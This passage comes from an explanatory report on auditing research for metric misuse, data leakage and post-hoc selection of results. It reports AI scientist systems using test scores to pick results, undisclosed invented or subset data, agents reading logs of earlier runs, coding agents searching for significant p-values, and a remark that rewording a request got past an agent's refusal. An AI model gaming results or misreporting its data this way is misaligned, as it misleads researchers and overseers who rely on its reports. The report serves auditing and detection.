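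The AI Scientist v2 usually reported both CWA and SWA or neither. In 16 of its 40 runs, it replaced them with something else, such as the F1 score, the training loss or a metric of its own. Training loss measures the model's errors on the examples it learned from, so it's a bad substitute for any test score. However, the instructions told the system to use metrics "like" CWA and SWA, which allows others, but later asked for test performance on the provided metrics. Luo and colleagues concluded that both systems made arbitrary choices and that neither showed signs of deliberate misuse.

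### Comparing the metrics computed with the metrics reported

To check for metric misuse, the auditor lists every metric that the code computes or the log prints, removes those reported in the paper, and checks whether the results on the remaining metrics are worse than the baseline's. Each comparison has to use the same metric, because an accuracy of 93% and an F1 score of 0.36 are on different scales.

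Take again the leaf-disease paper that aims to catch infections but reports only accuracy. The test set has 1,000 leaves, 80 of them infected. The new method finds 20 of the infected leaves and raises ten false alarms, while the earlier method finds 36 and raises 46. The log contains four metrics for each:

| Metric | New method | Earlier method | In the paper? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.0% | 91.0% | Yes |
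| Share of infected leaves found | 25% | 45% | No |
| Share of alarms that were correct | 67% | 44% | No |
| F1 score | 0.36 | 0.44 | No |

The new method is worse on two of the three missing metrics, including the one closest to the stated aim, and better on the third. The auditor should report that the accuracy figure hides a serious weakness. If the paper's aim were to avoid unnecessary spraying, false alarms would matter more and the same omissions would be less serious.

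Standard software often prints half a dozen metrics, so leaving one out of the paper is not a fault in itself, but it is a reason to look further. It helps a great deal if the version history contains a plan written before the experiment, because the auditor can check the paper against it line by line. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers and computer scientists, advises choosing one primary metric in advance, along with a few secondary ones to report whether or not they flatter the method.

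Without a plan, an auditor can compare the chosen metrics with those common in the field. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) used a language model to analyse 2,610 papers from three conferences. Among papers with yes-or-no classifiers, about 56% at the general machine-learning conference ICML used accuracy. At CHIL, a conference on machine learning in health, about 34% did, while 79% used AUC-ROC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Reporting only accuracy is therefore more unusual in a medical paper than in a general one. However, a metric's popularity is only weak evidence that it is a good choice, since a whole field can share a bad habit.

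The subtraction should also cover how authors combine scores. *Data Leakage and Redundancy in the LIT-PCBA Benchmark* (2025) examines a benchmark for finding molecules that act on particular proteins, where a method gets one score per protein. One method seemed to gain from using the three-dimensional structure of molecules. The advantage vanished when the comparison included both the mean and the median and scaled each score to the highest possible value for that protein. Which method looked better depended on how the scores were summarized, and an auditor who checked only metric names would have missed this because the underlying metric was the same throughout.

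Researchers can look for selective omission across a whole literature even without logs. *The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier* (2026) tested whether papers were more likely to report computing costs when the proposed AI method outperformed the alternative. A chi-squared test across 1,122 cases found no sign of this (p = 0.814). But the test only checked whether reporting was related to performance, so it would miss papers that left out costs because they were high, regardless of performance. Only the logs could supply those missing figures.

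### Selective benchmarks among human authors and AI developers

Human researchers can make a method look better by choosing which datasets to report. In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024) compared 13 forecasting methods on 13 benchmark datasets, then looked for small subsets that would favour each method. With four well-chosen datasets, a typical number for papers in the field, 46% of the methods could come first and 77% could finish in the top three. With three datasets, the figures were 54% and 92%. With six, 77% could still reach the top three.

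These figures describe only what authors could do. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) illustrates why it is hard to tell from papers alone whether they have done it. It quotes published papers that used only part of this public collection of datasets without explaining why, including one that used 48 of the 85 then available, and acknowledges that outsiders can't tell whether the authors picked the datasets that flattered their results. It then presents a worthless method that beats the standard baseline on all 20 datasets shown, which were chosen to produce that result.

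In *Bias in Filter Feature Selection Evaluation*, Ebiele, Bendechache and Brennan (2026) collected 28 studies of methods for choosing which input variables a model should use. They calculated each new method's win rate, the share of reported datasets on which it beat every baseline. The average win rate was 100% for papers from before 2010, which used an average of 3.4 datasets, and 68.5% for papers from the 2020s, which used an average of 11. This fits the idea that winning on every dataset is easier when the selection is small, but the average number of baselines also rose, from 2.6 to 7.7, which makes winning harder too. Ebiele and colleagues offer more direct evidence by citing six studies that gave results for only some of the datasets they mentioned or described. An auditor can find that discrepancy without logs, and could then use the logs to check whether the missing tests were run.

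A team can prevent the problem by choosing datasets with a rule that ignores the results. *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (2026) tests methods that select a small, representative set using only dataset properties known in advance. If the team commits to such a rule before the first experiment, an auditor can rerun it and check that it produces the same datasets.

AI developers also choose which benchmarks to highlight when they announce a new model. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, counted 231 benchmarks highlighted in 139 model releases by 11 developers during 2025. Most of them (63.2%) were used by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in a single release. Baack and colleagues argue that developers use highlighted benchmarks more for marketing than for scientific comparison. Such varied selection leaves room for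 flattering choices, but the count doesn't include the scores that developers obtained and left out.

A developer may leave out a benchmark score for reasons other than hiding a poor result. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that developers reported no score for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, or on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. The missing scores would probably have been excellent, because the best models now do so well on both tests that the results barely separate them. That may be why the developers left them out, though cost and marketing strategy are other possible reasons.

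Statistical evidence that developers choose benchmarks that flatter their models is weak so far. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) places models and benchmarks on a single scale of ability and difficulty, so that models tested on different benchmarks can be compared. It estimated each model's ability once from nine benchmarks that at least one major developer had reported and once from ten that none had. Estimates from the reported benchmarks were 0.12 units higher, on a scale where ability rises by about 0.55 units a year. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced a gap of similar size, with p-values between 0.1 and 0.37. The study is small, and it counts a benchmark as reported if any of eight developers had ever published a score on it, so it would not detect a developer that hid its own bad result on a popular benchmark.

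Accurate scores can still come from benchmarks chosen to flatter the result. Epoch AI, a research organisation, compared developers' own scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, with scores from its own tests. For seven models, including Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the scores differed by less than three percentage points. This is good evidence that the developers reported those scores honestly, but it doesn't show whether they chose their other benchmarks fairly.

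### Options that never reach the log

A log can't show an option that nobody considered. If the leaf team never heard of the field photographs, its records will contain no rejected dataset, low score or suspicious change of plan. The records will look the same if a researcher knew the field photographs were difficult and quietly kept them out of the project. A metric that nobody computed will also be missing from the records, but the auditor can often calculate it later from the saved answers.

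This problem is harder to investigate in an AI scientist system. Its language model was trained on many published papers and may select the usual datasets without listing alternatives, so the trace records the choice but not how it was made. An auditor can rerun the system and find that it nearly always selects the same datasets, but this won't explain why. Comparing them with the datasets other researchers use can reveal that one is missing. The auditor can then ask for a test on that dataset to see whether leaving it out made the result look better than it should.

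## How do code and logs reveal data leakage and undisclosed changes of data?

Leakage is easier to prove than a flattering choice of benchmark, because an auditor can often point to the line of code where test data entered the training. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, looked for leakage in research on predicting civil wars. Several papers in leading political science journals had reported that complex machine-learning models did much better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. According to *(Ir)Reproducible Machine Learning*, which covers the same review, 12 of the 15 relevant papers came with complete code and data. The reviewers read the text and code of all 12 and found errors in four, all of them forms of leakage. These were the only four of the 12 that claimed an advantage for machine learning.

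If four of the 12 papers had contained errors at random, the chance that they would be the four with bold claims for complex models is about 1 in 495. The reviewers presumably knew which papers made those claims and may have read them more closely. But they also corrected the errors and repeated the analyses, and the complex models were then not substantially better than logistic regression. In one paper, the team filled in missing values using the training and test data together. In two others, researchers wrongly reused a dataset with filled-in values, and in the fourth they gave the model proxies for the outcome as inputs. None of these errors was visible in the papers, according to the project's web page, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*.

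### Eight kinds of leakage

For their 2023 article, Kapoor and Narayanan collected 22 reviews from 17 fields that had found leakage in a total of 294 papers. By May 2024, the running list on the Princeton University page had grown to 41 reviews, 30 fields and 648 papers. These counts don't show what share of all papers has leakage, because the list includes only reviews that found problems. The true number of affected papers must be higher, because most of the reviewers had read only the papers and would have missed errors that appear only in the code.

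Kapoor and Narayanan sort the errors into eight types. The examples in the table apply them to the leaf-disease project.

| Type | Example | Where an auditor can look |
|---|---|---|
| No test set | The team scores the model on the photographs it learned from | The same data in the training and scoring steps |
| Preprocessing before the split | The team adjusts brightness using the average of all the photographs | The order of the steps in the code |
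| Feature selection before the split | The team keeps the colour measurements that best match the diagnoses in all the photographs | The order of the steps in the code |
| Duplicates | The same photograph is in both sets under two file names | A comparison of the files themselves |
| Illegitimate features | The inputs include the treatment that an expert prescribed for the plant | The list of inputs, and what each one means |
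| Temporal leakage | A model for forecasting outbreaks learns from 2025 data, and the team tests it on 2023 data | The dates in each set |
| Dependence between the sets | Pictures of the same leaf are in both sets | Records of which leaf each picture shows |
| Sampling bias | The team leaves hard-to-diagnose leaves out of the test set | Filters in the loading code; the number of photographs before and after |

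Someone who knows the programming language can often find the errors in the first three rows without knowing anything about plants, but recognizing illegitimate features requires knowledge of the subject. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a study that predicted high blood pressure. One of its inputs, which looks like any other column in the code, was whether the patient took drugs for high blood pressure.

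Whether a split leaks data also depends on what the paper claims. Another cited study used images from the same patients for training and testing, but claimed to predict gene mutations in new patients. The same split would have been acceptable if the study had made claims only about patients already in the data.

Sampling bias is leakage only in a loose sense, since no test data reaches the training. Kapoor and Narayanan include it because it also makes the model look better than it is. Their eight types do not separately list tuning on the test set, although it breaks their general rule that training and test sets must stay apart at every step. Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues (2022) call such tuning multi-test leakage in *Data Leakage in Notebooks*.

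### A leak in one line of code

To show how much damage a small error can do, Yang and colleagues wrote a program that finds a pattern where none exists. It creates a table with 200 rows and 10,000 columns of random numbers, and gives each row one of two labels at random. A model can learn nothing useful from such data, so its accuracy should be about 50%. The program reports 76%. This is a simplified version of the steps that matter:

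```python
selector = SelectKBest(k=25)
X_small = selector.fit_transform(X, y)     # faulty: uses all 200 rows
X_train, X_test, y_train, y_test = train_test_split(X_small, y)

model.fit(X_train, y_train)
print(model.score(X_test, y_test))
```

`X` is the table of numbers and `y` contains the labels. The faulty line keeps the 25 columns, out of 10,000 random ones, that best match the labels. Some columns will match well by chance, and the line selects them using all 200 rows, including the ones later used for testing. The splitting function puts a quarter of the rows in the test set by default, so 76% means 38 correct answers out of 50. Someone guessing by coin toss would do that well only about once in 6,500 attempts.

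The repair is to split the data first and choose the columns from the training rows alone:

```python
X_train, X_test, y_train, y_test = train_test_split(X, y)
selector = SelectKBest(k=25)
X_train_small = selector.fit_transform(X_train, y_train)   # 150 rows
X_test_small = selector.transform(X_test)

model.fit(X_train_small, y_train)
print(model.score(X_test_small, y_test))
```

The program still reduces the test rows to the same 25 columns, but they no longer influence which columns it keeps.

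Both versions print only a score, so a good score would be the only suspicious thing in the log. If the programmer had also printed the size of the table at each step, the log of the faulty version would list 200 rows when the program chose the columns and 150 when it trained the model. In the repaired version, both numbers would be 150. An auditor without such a log has to find the error in the code.

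Running the repaired program then shows how much the leak mattered. Yang and colleagues note that preprocessing leakage often has only a marginal effect, because the training and test data are usually very similar. Adjusting brightness with an average over 10,000 photographs instead of 8,000 will hardly change a score. An auditor who finds a leak should therefore also report the corrected result, if the data are available.

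### Programs that follow the data

In a long program, the faulty line may be hundreds of lines away from the split. Yang and colleagues built a tool that finds such errors by static analysis, examining code without running it. The tool traces each table of data from where the program loads it to where a model trains on it or makes predictions from it.

It also sorts the operations into three groups. The first group changes each row separately, such as by replacing a missing value with zero, and can't carry information from one row to another. The second combines many rows, such as by calculating an average or choosing the best columns, so its result may contain information about the test data. The third creates new rows from old ones, which can put near-copies of the same example in both the training and test data.

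The tool then looks for three patterns. It reports preprocessing leakage if the training data depend on a calculation that combined rows related to the test data, as in the example above. It reports overlap leakage if the training and test data share rows. For multi-test leakage, it has to infer whether data were meant for validation or testing, because the code for both looks the same. It treats any data used for scoring more than once as validation data, and issues a warning if the program used none of the data only once.

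To measure the tool's accuracy, Yang and colleagues hand-labelled 100 randomly chosen notebooks, which are documents that combine code with its output. The tool could process 94 of them. It found 40 of the 59 leaks (67.8% recall) and raised only one false alarm (97.6% precision). The published accuracy of 92.9% is less impressive than it sounds, because a tool that never reported a leak would have been right in 79% of the 282 judgments, three for each notebook. The low rate of false alarms is more useful, since an auditor can take almost every warning seriously. The manual labels also contained errors, and the researchers corrected them for seven notebooks after comparing them with the tool's results.

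They then ran it on 107,603 public notebooks from GitHub, and it flagged leakage in 29.6% of them. The share was 33.0% among homework assignments and 16.2% among tutorials. Nobody checked these warnings individually, and most of the notebooks were not part of published research, so the figures are evidence that the mistake is common, but not an estimate of its rate in scientific papers.

Six of the 19 missed leaks involved software libraries that the tool didn't support. In three others, the program had saved a model to a file and loaded it again, a step the tool couldn't trace. The tool also examines only one version of one notebook, so it can't detect that a researcher changed a setting and ran the same test again. Yang and colleagues chose not to have the tool look for inputs that give away the answer or splits that ignore links between rows, because finding them requires understanding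 what the data mean.

Later tools have made this kind of analysis stricter or easier to use. Urban, Subotić and Drobnjaković use abstract interpretation, a method of reasoning about every way a program could run, to try to prove that a notebook has no leakage before anyone trains the model. They tested their tool on 2,111 notebooks from the competition site Kaggle. *LeakageDetector 2.0* (2025) describes a code editor extension that builds on the analysis by Yang and colleagues and suggests fixes.

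Estimates of how common leakage is depend heavily on the tool and the sample. Alturayeif and Hassine (2025), in *Data leakage detection in machine learning code*, report that an analysis by Drobnjaković, Subotić and Urban found 30 real leaks in 2,088 notebooks, or about one per 70 notebooks, with a precision of 94%. Yang and colleagues reported preprocessing leakage in about 56% of the notebooks they took from two Kaggle competitions. They had picked competitions that required a lot of preprocessing, but the gap is so large that the two tools probably also differ in what they count as a leak or how many they miss.

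Alturayeif and Hassine labelled 1,904 pieces of code and trained models to recognise leakage in them, instead of writing rules by hand. The best model reached an F-2 score of 0.72, where 1 is perfect and missed leaks count more heavily than false alarms.

*scicode-lint* (Samsonau, 2026) uses language models in two stages. A powerful model writes detailed questions about 66 kinds of error, and a small model that runs on a single graphics card answers them for each file. On notebooks that Yang and colleagues had labelled by hand, the tool found every case of preprocessing leakage, but 35% of its warnings were wrong. It found only 18% of the multi-test leaks and none of the overlap leaks. On code from published papers that Samsonau had not used to develop the tool, a language model judged 54% of the warnings valid across all kinds of error, but no human checked its judgments.

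Data-flow analysis is therefore the better first step for the leaks it covers, and an auditor can use a language model to find passages to check more closely. A larger model might do better than the small one Samsonau used.

### How wrong labels can expose peeking

Luo and colleagues tested the two AI scientist systems for leakage without relying on the code. They put wrong answers in the test set, so a system could get an implausibly high score only by looking at those answers. The idea came from a 2024 proposal by Federico Echenique and Kevin He to add noise to published data as bait for p-hackers.

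Suppose that researchers flip a share *e* of the test labels at random, changing positive to negative and the reverse. Let *a* be the method's accuracy on the true labels. When a label is unflipped, the method scores a point by giving the true answer. When a label is flipped, it scores a point only by giving the wrong one. A method that knows nothing about the flips will be equally accurate in both groups, apart from luck, so its expected score is

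score = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e* = *e* + *a*(1 − 2*e*)

If *e* is less than one half, this increases with *a*, reaching a maximum of 1 − *e* when the method is perfect (*a* = 1). With 20% of the labels flipped, the expected score is at most 80%, even for a method that has found the exact rule.

In one run, the training labels were correct and 20% of the validation and test labels were wrong. Agent Laboratory developed a model with a training accuracy of 99.64%. If the model recognised the true labels of new sequences equally well, its expected test score under the formula was 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9964, or 79.8%. The system reported 79.79%.

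A score can exceed the ceiling by luck, especially on a small test set. If each of *n* labels has an independent chance *e* of being flipped, the standard deviation of the score is √(*e*(1 − *e*) ÷ *n*), however good the method is. Even a perfect blind method will score three or more standard deviations above the ceiling only about once in 700 tests. The table gives that threshold for the two noise levels Luo and colleagues used.

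| Number of test sequences | 20% flipped, ceiling 80% | 30% flipped, ceiling 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 92.0% | 83.7% |
| 500 | 85.4% | 76.1% |
| 1,000 | 83.8% | 74.3% |
| 10,000 | 81.2% | 71.4% |

With the experiment's 10,000 test sequences, even a score one or two points above the ceiling would be suspicious. If the researchers flip exactly 20% of the labels, instead of flipping each label with 20% probability, luck matters even less, and a perfect blind method scores exactly 80%.

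A method can peek at the test set and still score below the ceiling. If it would score *q* without peeking but has memorised the recorded labels for a share *s* of the test set, its score becomes *s* + (1 − *s*)*q*. This exceeds the ceiling only if *s* is greater than (1 − *e* − *q*) ÷ (1 − *q*). With a ceiling of 80%, a method that would otherwise score 78% exceeds it after memorising about 9% of the test labels, while one that would otherwise score 60% has to memorise more than half. Weaker forms of peeking, such as using the test score to choose among a few settings, usually raise the score by much less.

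The test also detects only the use of test labels. Averaging over the training and test inputs together gives no information about which labels are wrong, and an input that reveals the true answer doesn't help predict the flipped labels. Both kinds of leakage can therefore raise a score without pushing it past the ceiling.

As a related check on AI agents that analyse data, *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues) proposes making reasonable changes to the data to test whether an agent can reliably distinguish a real pattern from noise.

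### Scores of 100% without peeking

Luo and colleagues ran each AI scientist system 20 times on the symbol puzzle. They flipped 20% or 30% of the labels, either in all three sets or only in the validation and test sets. Their text mentions four repetitions of each combination, but the results tables list five. The instructions to the systems did not disclose the wrong labels, gave a best-known score equal to the ceiling, and stated that the test labels were withheld. But the systems calculated test accuracy themselves, so they must have had some access to those labels, which made peeking possible.

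The researchers concluded that neither system had peeked. They did find seven runs in which a system had used only part of the dataset or invented a new one:

| System | Run | Ceiling | Reported test accuracy | What the system had done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | 11 | 70% | 66.00% | Invented a dataset |
| Agent Laboratory | 16 | 70% | 71.00% | Used part of the dataset |
| The AI Scientist v2 | 3 | 80% | 80.30% | One or the other |
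| The AI Scientist v2 | 7 | 80% | 100% | One or the other |
| The AI Scientist v2 | 8 | 80% | 100% | One or the other |
| The AI Scientist v2 | 11 | 70% | 97.48% | One or the other |
| The AI Scientist v2 | 13 | 70% | 100% | One or the other |

A system can score 100% against a ceiling of 80% without looking at the test data, because the ceiling applies only to the test set that the researchers corrupted. If the system generates its own sequences and labels them correctly, a good method can reach 100%, though on a different test from the one in its instructions.

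Luo and colleagues don't specify which of the five runs by The AI Scientist v2 used invented data. Testing on a small random sample of the corrupted test set is unlikely to explain the perfect scores. With 20% of the labels wrong, a method that always predicted the true label would match all the labels in a sample of 20 sequences only about 1% of the time, and almost never in a sample of 100. Invented data, or a test on correctly labelled training sequences where those existed, would explain the scores much better.

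The 71% in Agent Laboratory's 16th run is less remarkable. On 1,000 sequences, a perfect blind method would score at least that high about a quarter of the time. On the full 10,000, the chance would be between 1% and 2%. The size of the test set can therefore affect whether a score is suspicious, and the paper did not indicate that the system had used only part of the data.

Run 11 by Agent Laboratory is the most useful warning for auditors because the system invented its data but scored 66%, below the ceiling, so the noisy labels would not have exposed the change. The researchers found it in the code and logs. They evidently didn't limit their code review to runs with suspicious scores, although they don't describe how thoroughly they checked the others. Those checks matter because nine of Agent Laboratory's 20 scores were more than ten points below the ceiling, where an auditor could learn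 little about peeking from the scores alone.

Neither of the two Agent Laboratory papers disclosed the change of data. Luo and colleagues report that the final papers from The AI Scientist v2 sometimes failed to disclose it, but they don't give a count. They suspect that the system's internal feedback rewards quick solutions with high scores and doesn't enforce the planned procedure, but did not test this explanation.

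A paper misleads readers when it presents a result from a small subset or invented data as if it came from the full dataset. Both kinds of data are often useful during development. A researcher may try an idea on 500 examples before spending a day on the full set, or use invented data to check that a program runs. To find out which data produced the published result, an auditor can compare the paper's description with the files the code opens and the number of examples in each set, which many programs print as they run. Code that generates examples or keeps only the first few hundred is also worth checking. Such code may run only when the real file fails to load, so only the log can show whether it ran.

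Of Agent Laboratory's 20 published test accuracies, 17 are exact multiples of 0.1%, such as 50.2% or 69.5%. If the system had calculated them on 10,000 sequences and reported them to two decimal places, we would expect only about two such multiples. The system may have rounded its results, or it may have tested on 500 or 1,000 sequences more often than the researchers noticed. The logs or saved predictions would show how many sequences it used.

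### Leaks through an agent's access to files and the web

An AI agent can also find the answers outside its dataset. If it can search the web, it may find a published solution to its task. If its task is to repair a program and its copy of the program includes later versions, it may find the finished repair there. The agent can then write code that looks like an independent solution. A reviewer who reads that code, or runs a tool that follows data through it, will find nothing wrong. Only the agent trace can reveal the search or the opened file.

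*An AI Scientist Benchmark* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) describes Albert, a system of AI agents built at ARIA, a British agency that funds research. Albert had to run experiments in simulated worlds to discover their invented scientific laws, and each model made three attempts in each world. In early runs, agents could see old logs or folders shared with other runs, and some tried to read about earlier attempts instead of working out the laws from new experiments.

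This ruined the comparison, because an agent could benefit from another's discoveries. Rowstron and Chadha don't regard it as cheating in a moral sense, since an old log is useful evidence and a capable agent will look for such evidence. They responded by isolating the runs and restricting what the agents could remember. They also recommend audit trails that show which experiment each observation came from. Their report shows that such leaks happen, but it doesn't state how many runs were affected or how much the scores rose.

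Test data can leak into a real research project in the same way, as happened when DiscoveryAgent gained access to test data while developing a model. To check for this, an auditor can list every file and web page the agent opened, then cross off those the task required. Any remaining item that contains test labels, published answers or results from earlier runs needs an explanation. The auditor can also check when the agent opened each item. If it opened a file of answers before writing its solution, the result can't count as independent, but opening the same file after the final score may have been harmless. A trace that records only the agent's messages isn't enough for this check, because an agent may never mention a file it has read.

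## How does the list of all runs expose post-hoc selection?

Suppose the leaf team has 20 versions of a model, each of which would diagnose 70% of all leaf photographs correctly. On a test set of 1,000 photographs, they will still get different scores, because each will happen to do better or worse on that particular set. The standard error, which measures the typical size of this luck, is

√(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.0145

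or about 1.45 percentage points. If the errors of the 20 versions are independent, the highest score will on average be 1.87 standard errors above 70%. A team that publishes only that score will report about 72.7% for a model whose true accuracy is 70%. That could turn a tie with the best earlier method into an apparent improvement.

The gain from luck grows slowly with the number of variants and shrinks on a larger test set:

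| Equally good variants | Expected gain of the best, in standard errors | Gain with 1,000 test items | Gain with 10,000 test items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.7 points | 0.5 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.2 points | 0.7 points |
| 20 | 1.87 | 2.7 points | 0.9 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.6 points | 1.1 points |

In practice, the errors are rarely independent, because all the variants are scored on the same test set. Most variants will probably get a blurred photograph wrong, so if the test set happens to contain many of them, all the scores fall together. Picking the highest score gains nothing from luck that every variant shares. If each pair of scores has a correlation of ρ, the expected gain is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With a correlation of 0.75, the best of 20 gains about 1.4 points instead of 2.7. An auditor who has every variant's answers to every test item can estimate the correlation.

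The variants may also differ in real quality. The leaf team's 20 runs scored between 65% and 74%, a range of nine points. Twenty equally good variants with independent errors would typically span about 5.4 points on 1,000 photographs, so some of the runs were probably better than others. If the true accuracies follow a bell curve and the scores centre on 69.5%, luck accounts for a little over a third of the top run's 4.5-point lead over that centre, and the best guess for its accuracy on new photographs is about 72%.

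### Reconstructing the run history

For this kind of calculation, an auditor needs to know how many runs there were and which ones used the test set. The auditor can then work out how the team chose its main result from the order of the runs, when the work stopped and which run became the headline. Suppose the log below comes from a smaller leaf project whose paper reports a test accuracy of 73.4%, against 72.0% for the best earlier method.

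```
Run  Started    Change                        Validation  Test
 1   Mon 09:10  first version                 66.8%       not run
 2   Mon 11:30  longer training               68.9%       not run
 3   Mon 14:05  larger photographs            70.2%       69.1%
 4   Tue 09:20  colour correction             70.9%       70.4%
 5   Tue 11:45  stronger colour correction    crashed     not run
 6   Tue 12:10  same as 5, bug fixed          69.7%       68.8%
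 7   Tue 15:00  back to 4, slower learning    72.1%       70.6%
 8   Wed 09:15  same as 7, seed 2             71.8%       71.3%
 9   Wed 11:40  same as 7, seed 3             71.5%       69.9%
10   Wed 14:05  same as 7, seed 4             71.7%       73.4%
```

The team started ten runs, finished nine and tested seven. Only the seven tested runs matter when estimating how much luck could have raised the best test score. If the seven variants were equally good and their errors were independent, the best one would gain about two points by chance on 1,000 test photographs.

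The headline result came from run 10. The last four runs differ only in the random seed, a number that fixes the chance elements of training, such as the order of the photographs. Run 10 had the third-best validation score of those four, so the team had no reason to prefer it on that basis. If the team had chosen by validation score, it would have published run 7, whose test score of 70.6% is below the earlier method's. The average test score across the four seeds, 71.3%, is also below the earlier method's.

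The timing also suggests post-hoc selection, because the work stopped as soon as a test score passed 72.0%. A team that keeps changing the seed until it beats the earlier method has a good chance of succeeding eventually, even if its own method is slightly worse.

The list of runs doesn't always show why the team made a decision. Both scores had fallen by the end of run 6, and the team went back to the settings of run 4. The drop in the validation score alone would have justified that decision, so only notes or an agent trace could show which score the team acted on. The count of seven is also a minimum, since someone may have deleted runs from the log.

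Luo and colleagues gave their auditor a rule that flags a test score significantly higher than the training and validation scores. It would be little help here, because run 10's test score exceeds its validation score by only 1.7 points, barely more than one standard error. Another of their rules, which compares the reported result with all the runs in the logs, would catch the problem.

### Swapping the test scores

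Both AI scientist systems that Luo and colleagues studied choose among finished experiments automatically. Agent Laboratory gives each experiment a score between 0 and 1 and builds on the one with the highest score. The AI Scientist v2 compares the experiments and picks one to develop further or report. In both systems, the selection step has access to the test results.

To find out whether those results affected the choice, the researchers took 20 research projects from each system and picked five candidate experiments per project that ranked in the same order on the training, validation and test data. They then made a second version of each set in which they reversed only the test scores, so that the candidate with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score. A selector that ignored test scores should choose each candidate about as often in both versions.

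| Rank on training and validation | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, test scores reversed | The AI Scientist v2, original | The AI Scientist v2, test scores reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

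Test scores clearly influenced which candidate The AI Scientist v2 chose. It never chose the candidate with the worst training and validation scores until that candidate also had the best test score, and then it chose it almost half the time. Agent Laboratory reacted less strongly and still chose the candidate with the best training and validation scores most often.

Each percentage comes from 200 trials, ten for each of 20 projects, but the published chi-squared tests treat all the trials as independent. In the most pessimistic case, where all ten repeats of a project give the same answer, the test statistics should be a tenth as large. The p-value would then be about 0.18 for Agent Laboratory and 0.002 for The AI Scientist v2. The correct p-values are probably between these and the tiny published ones, and comparing the two versions project by project would be a more sensitive test. The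 published statistic for The AI Scientist v2, 179.59, seems to contain a typo, because the percentages give 174.59, but the difference is too small to matter.

The shift could be partly innocent, because a researcher who saw excellent validation scores next to a poor test score might suspect a fault and avoid that candidate. But that suspicion wouldn't justify choosing the candidate with the worst validation score, and an unexpectedly high test score should raise suspicion too.

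The experiment shows a tendency to select on test scores, but not how much this inflated any published number. The test set had 10,000 sequences, so if five equally good candidates each had a true accuracy of 70%, picking the best scorer would add only about half a percentage point by luck. The inflation could grow over a long project, because both systems can build on the winner and then choose again.

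### Private versions on a public leaderboard

Companies can also test many versions of a language model and publish the score of only one. On the leaderboard Chatbot Arena, users vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers, and a statistical model turns the votes into scores. For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) collected samples of these comparisons from January to March 2025 and looked for unreleased models. They found 27 private variants from Meta, tested shortly before the release of its Llama 4 models, and ten from Google. The companies didn't have to publish the scores of the variants they dropped.

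Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard. In a small experiment, they submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that the gap is ordinary statistical noise because the margins of error overlap. That is true, but a company that can publish only the higher score benefits from the noise.

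The published margins are about 20 points either way. If these are 95% intervals, the standard error is about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would gain a little over 20 points from selection. Correlation would reduce this gain less than in the leaf example, because different voters judge each copy on different questions.

Singh and colleagues also simulated the effect, but their paper reports conflicting gains, about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Arena put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The standard error is larger with fewer votes, so this is compatible with a gain of 20 points in that case. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a critique of the simulation, objects that it combines lucky scores with real differences between variants, and argues that a benchmark is supposed to help developers find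 their best model. The distinction is sound, so neither 50 nor 100 points can be taken as the effect of luck alone. Even so, a company that submits one model has to compete against the best of many from another company.

The two sides also prefer different remedies. Singh and colleagues want the leaderboard to publish every score permanently, including those of private variants, and to limit how many variants a company can test at once, for example to three. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) still allows several private variants and gives their results only to the developer. If a model was tested before release, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released version. These new votes gradually remove the effect of luck from the score, but outsiders still can't see how many variants the company tried.

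### Do coding agents search for significant results?

In many data analyses, the result people hope for is a low p-value. Gunsilius and colleagues simulated data on an imaginary employment programme with no real effects. An agent could choose which participants to include and which of nine outcomes to analyse, each measured at six and 12 months. GPT-6-Luna reported a significant result in 97 of 99 datasets.

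The researchers also ran the agents' analysis programs on new data with no real effects. The programs gave significant results only 4.1% to 5.9% of the time, close to the 5% expected by chance. The tests were therefore sound, and almost all the original findings came from choosing an analysis after looking at the data. Some agents tried to correct for the number of analyses they had run, but this didn't solve the problem because they had also chosen that set of analyses after seeing the data.

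A human may encourage the search for a favourable result. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an AI agent that helps with A/B tests, in which a company shows different versions of a product to different people. In some sessions, the agent recommended techniques such as removing the days with unfavourable results. One user asked it whether any seven-day period was significant. The company's team now audits completed sessions for searches across metrics or time windows, exclusions added after the results came in, and experiments extended after someone had seen the results. Such an audit needs the user's messages as well as the agent's code.

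Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026) tested two agents in 640 sessions, using data from four published papers that had found no effect. Both agents refused when explicitly asked for significant results. But *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* cites the same work as evidence that rewording such a request can get past the refusal.

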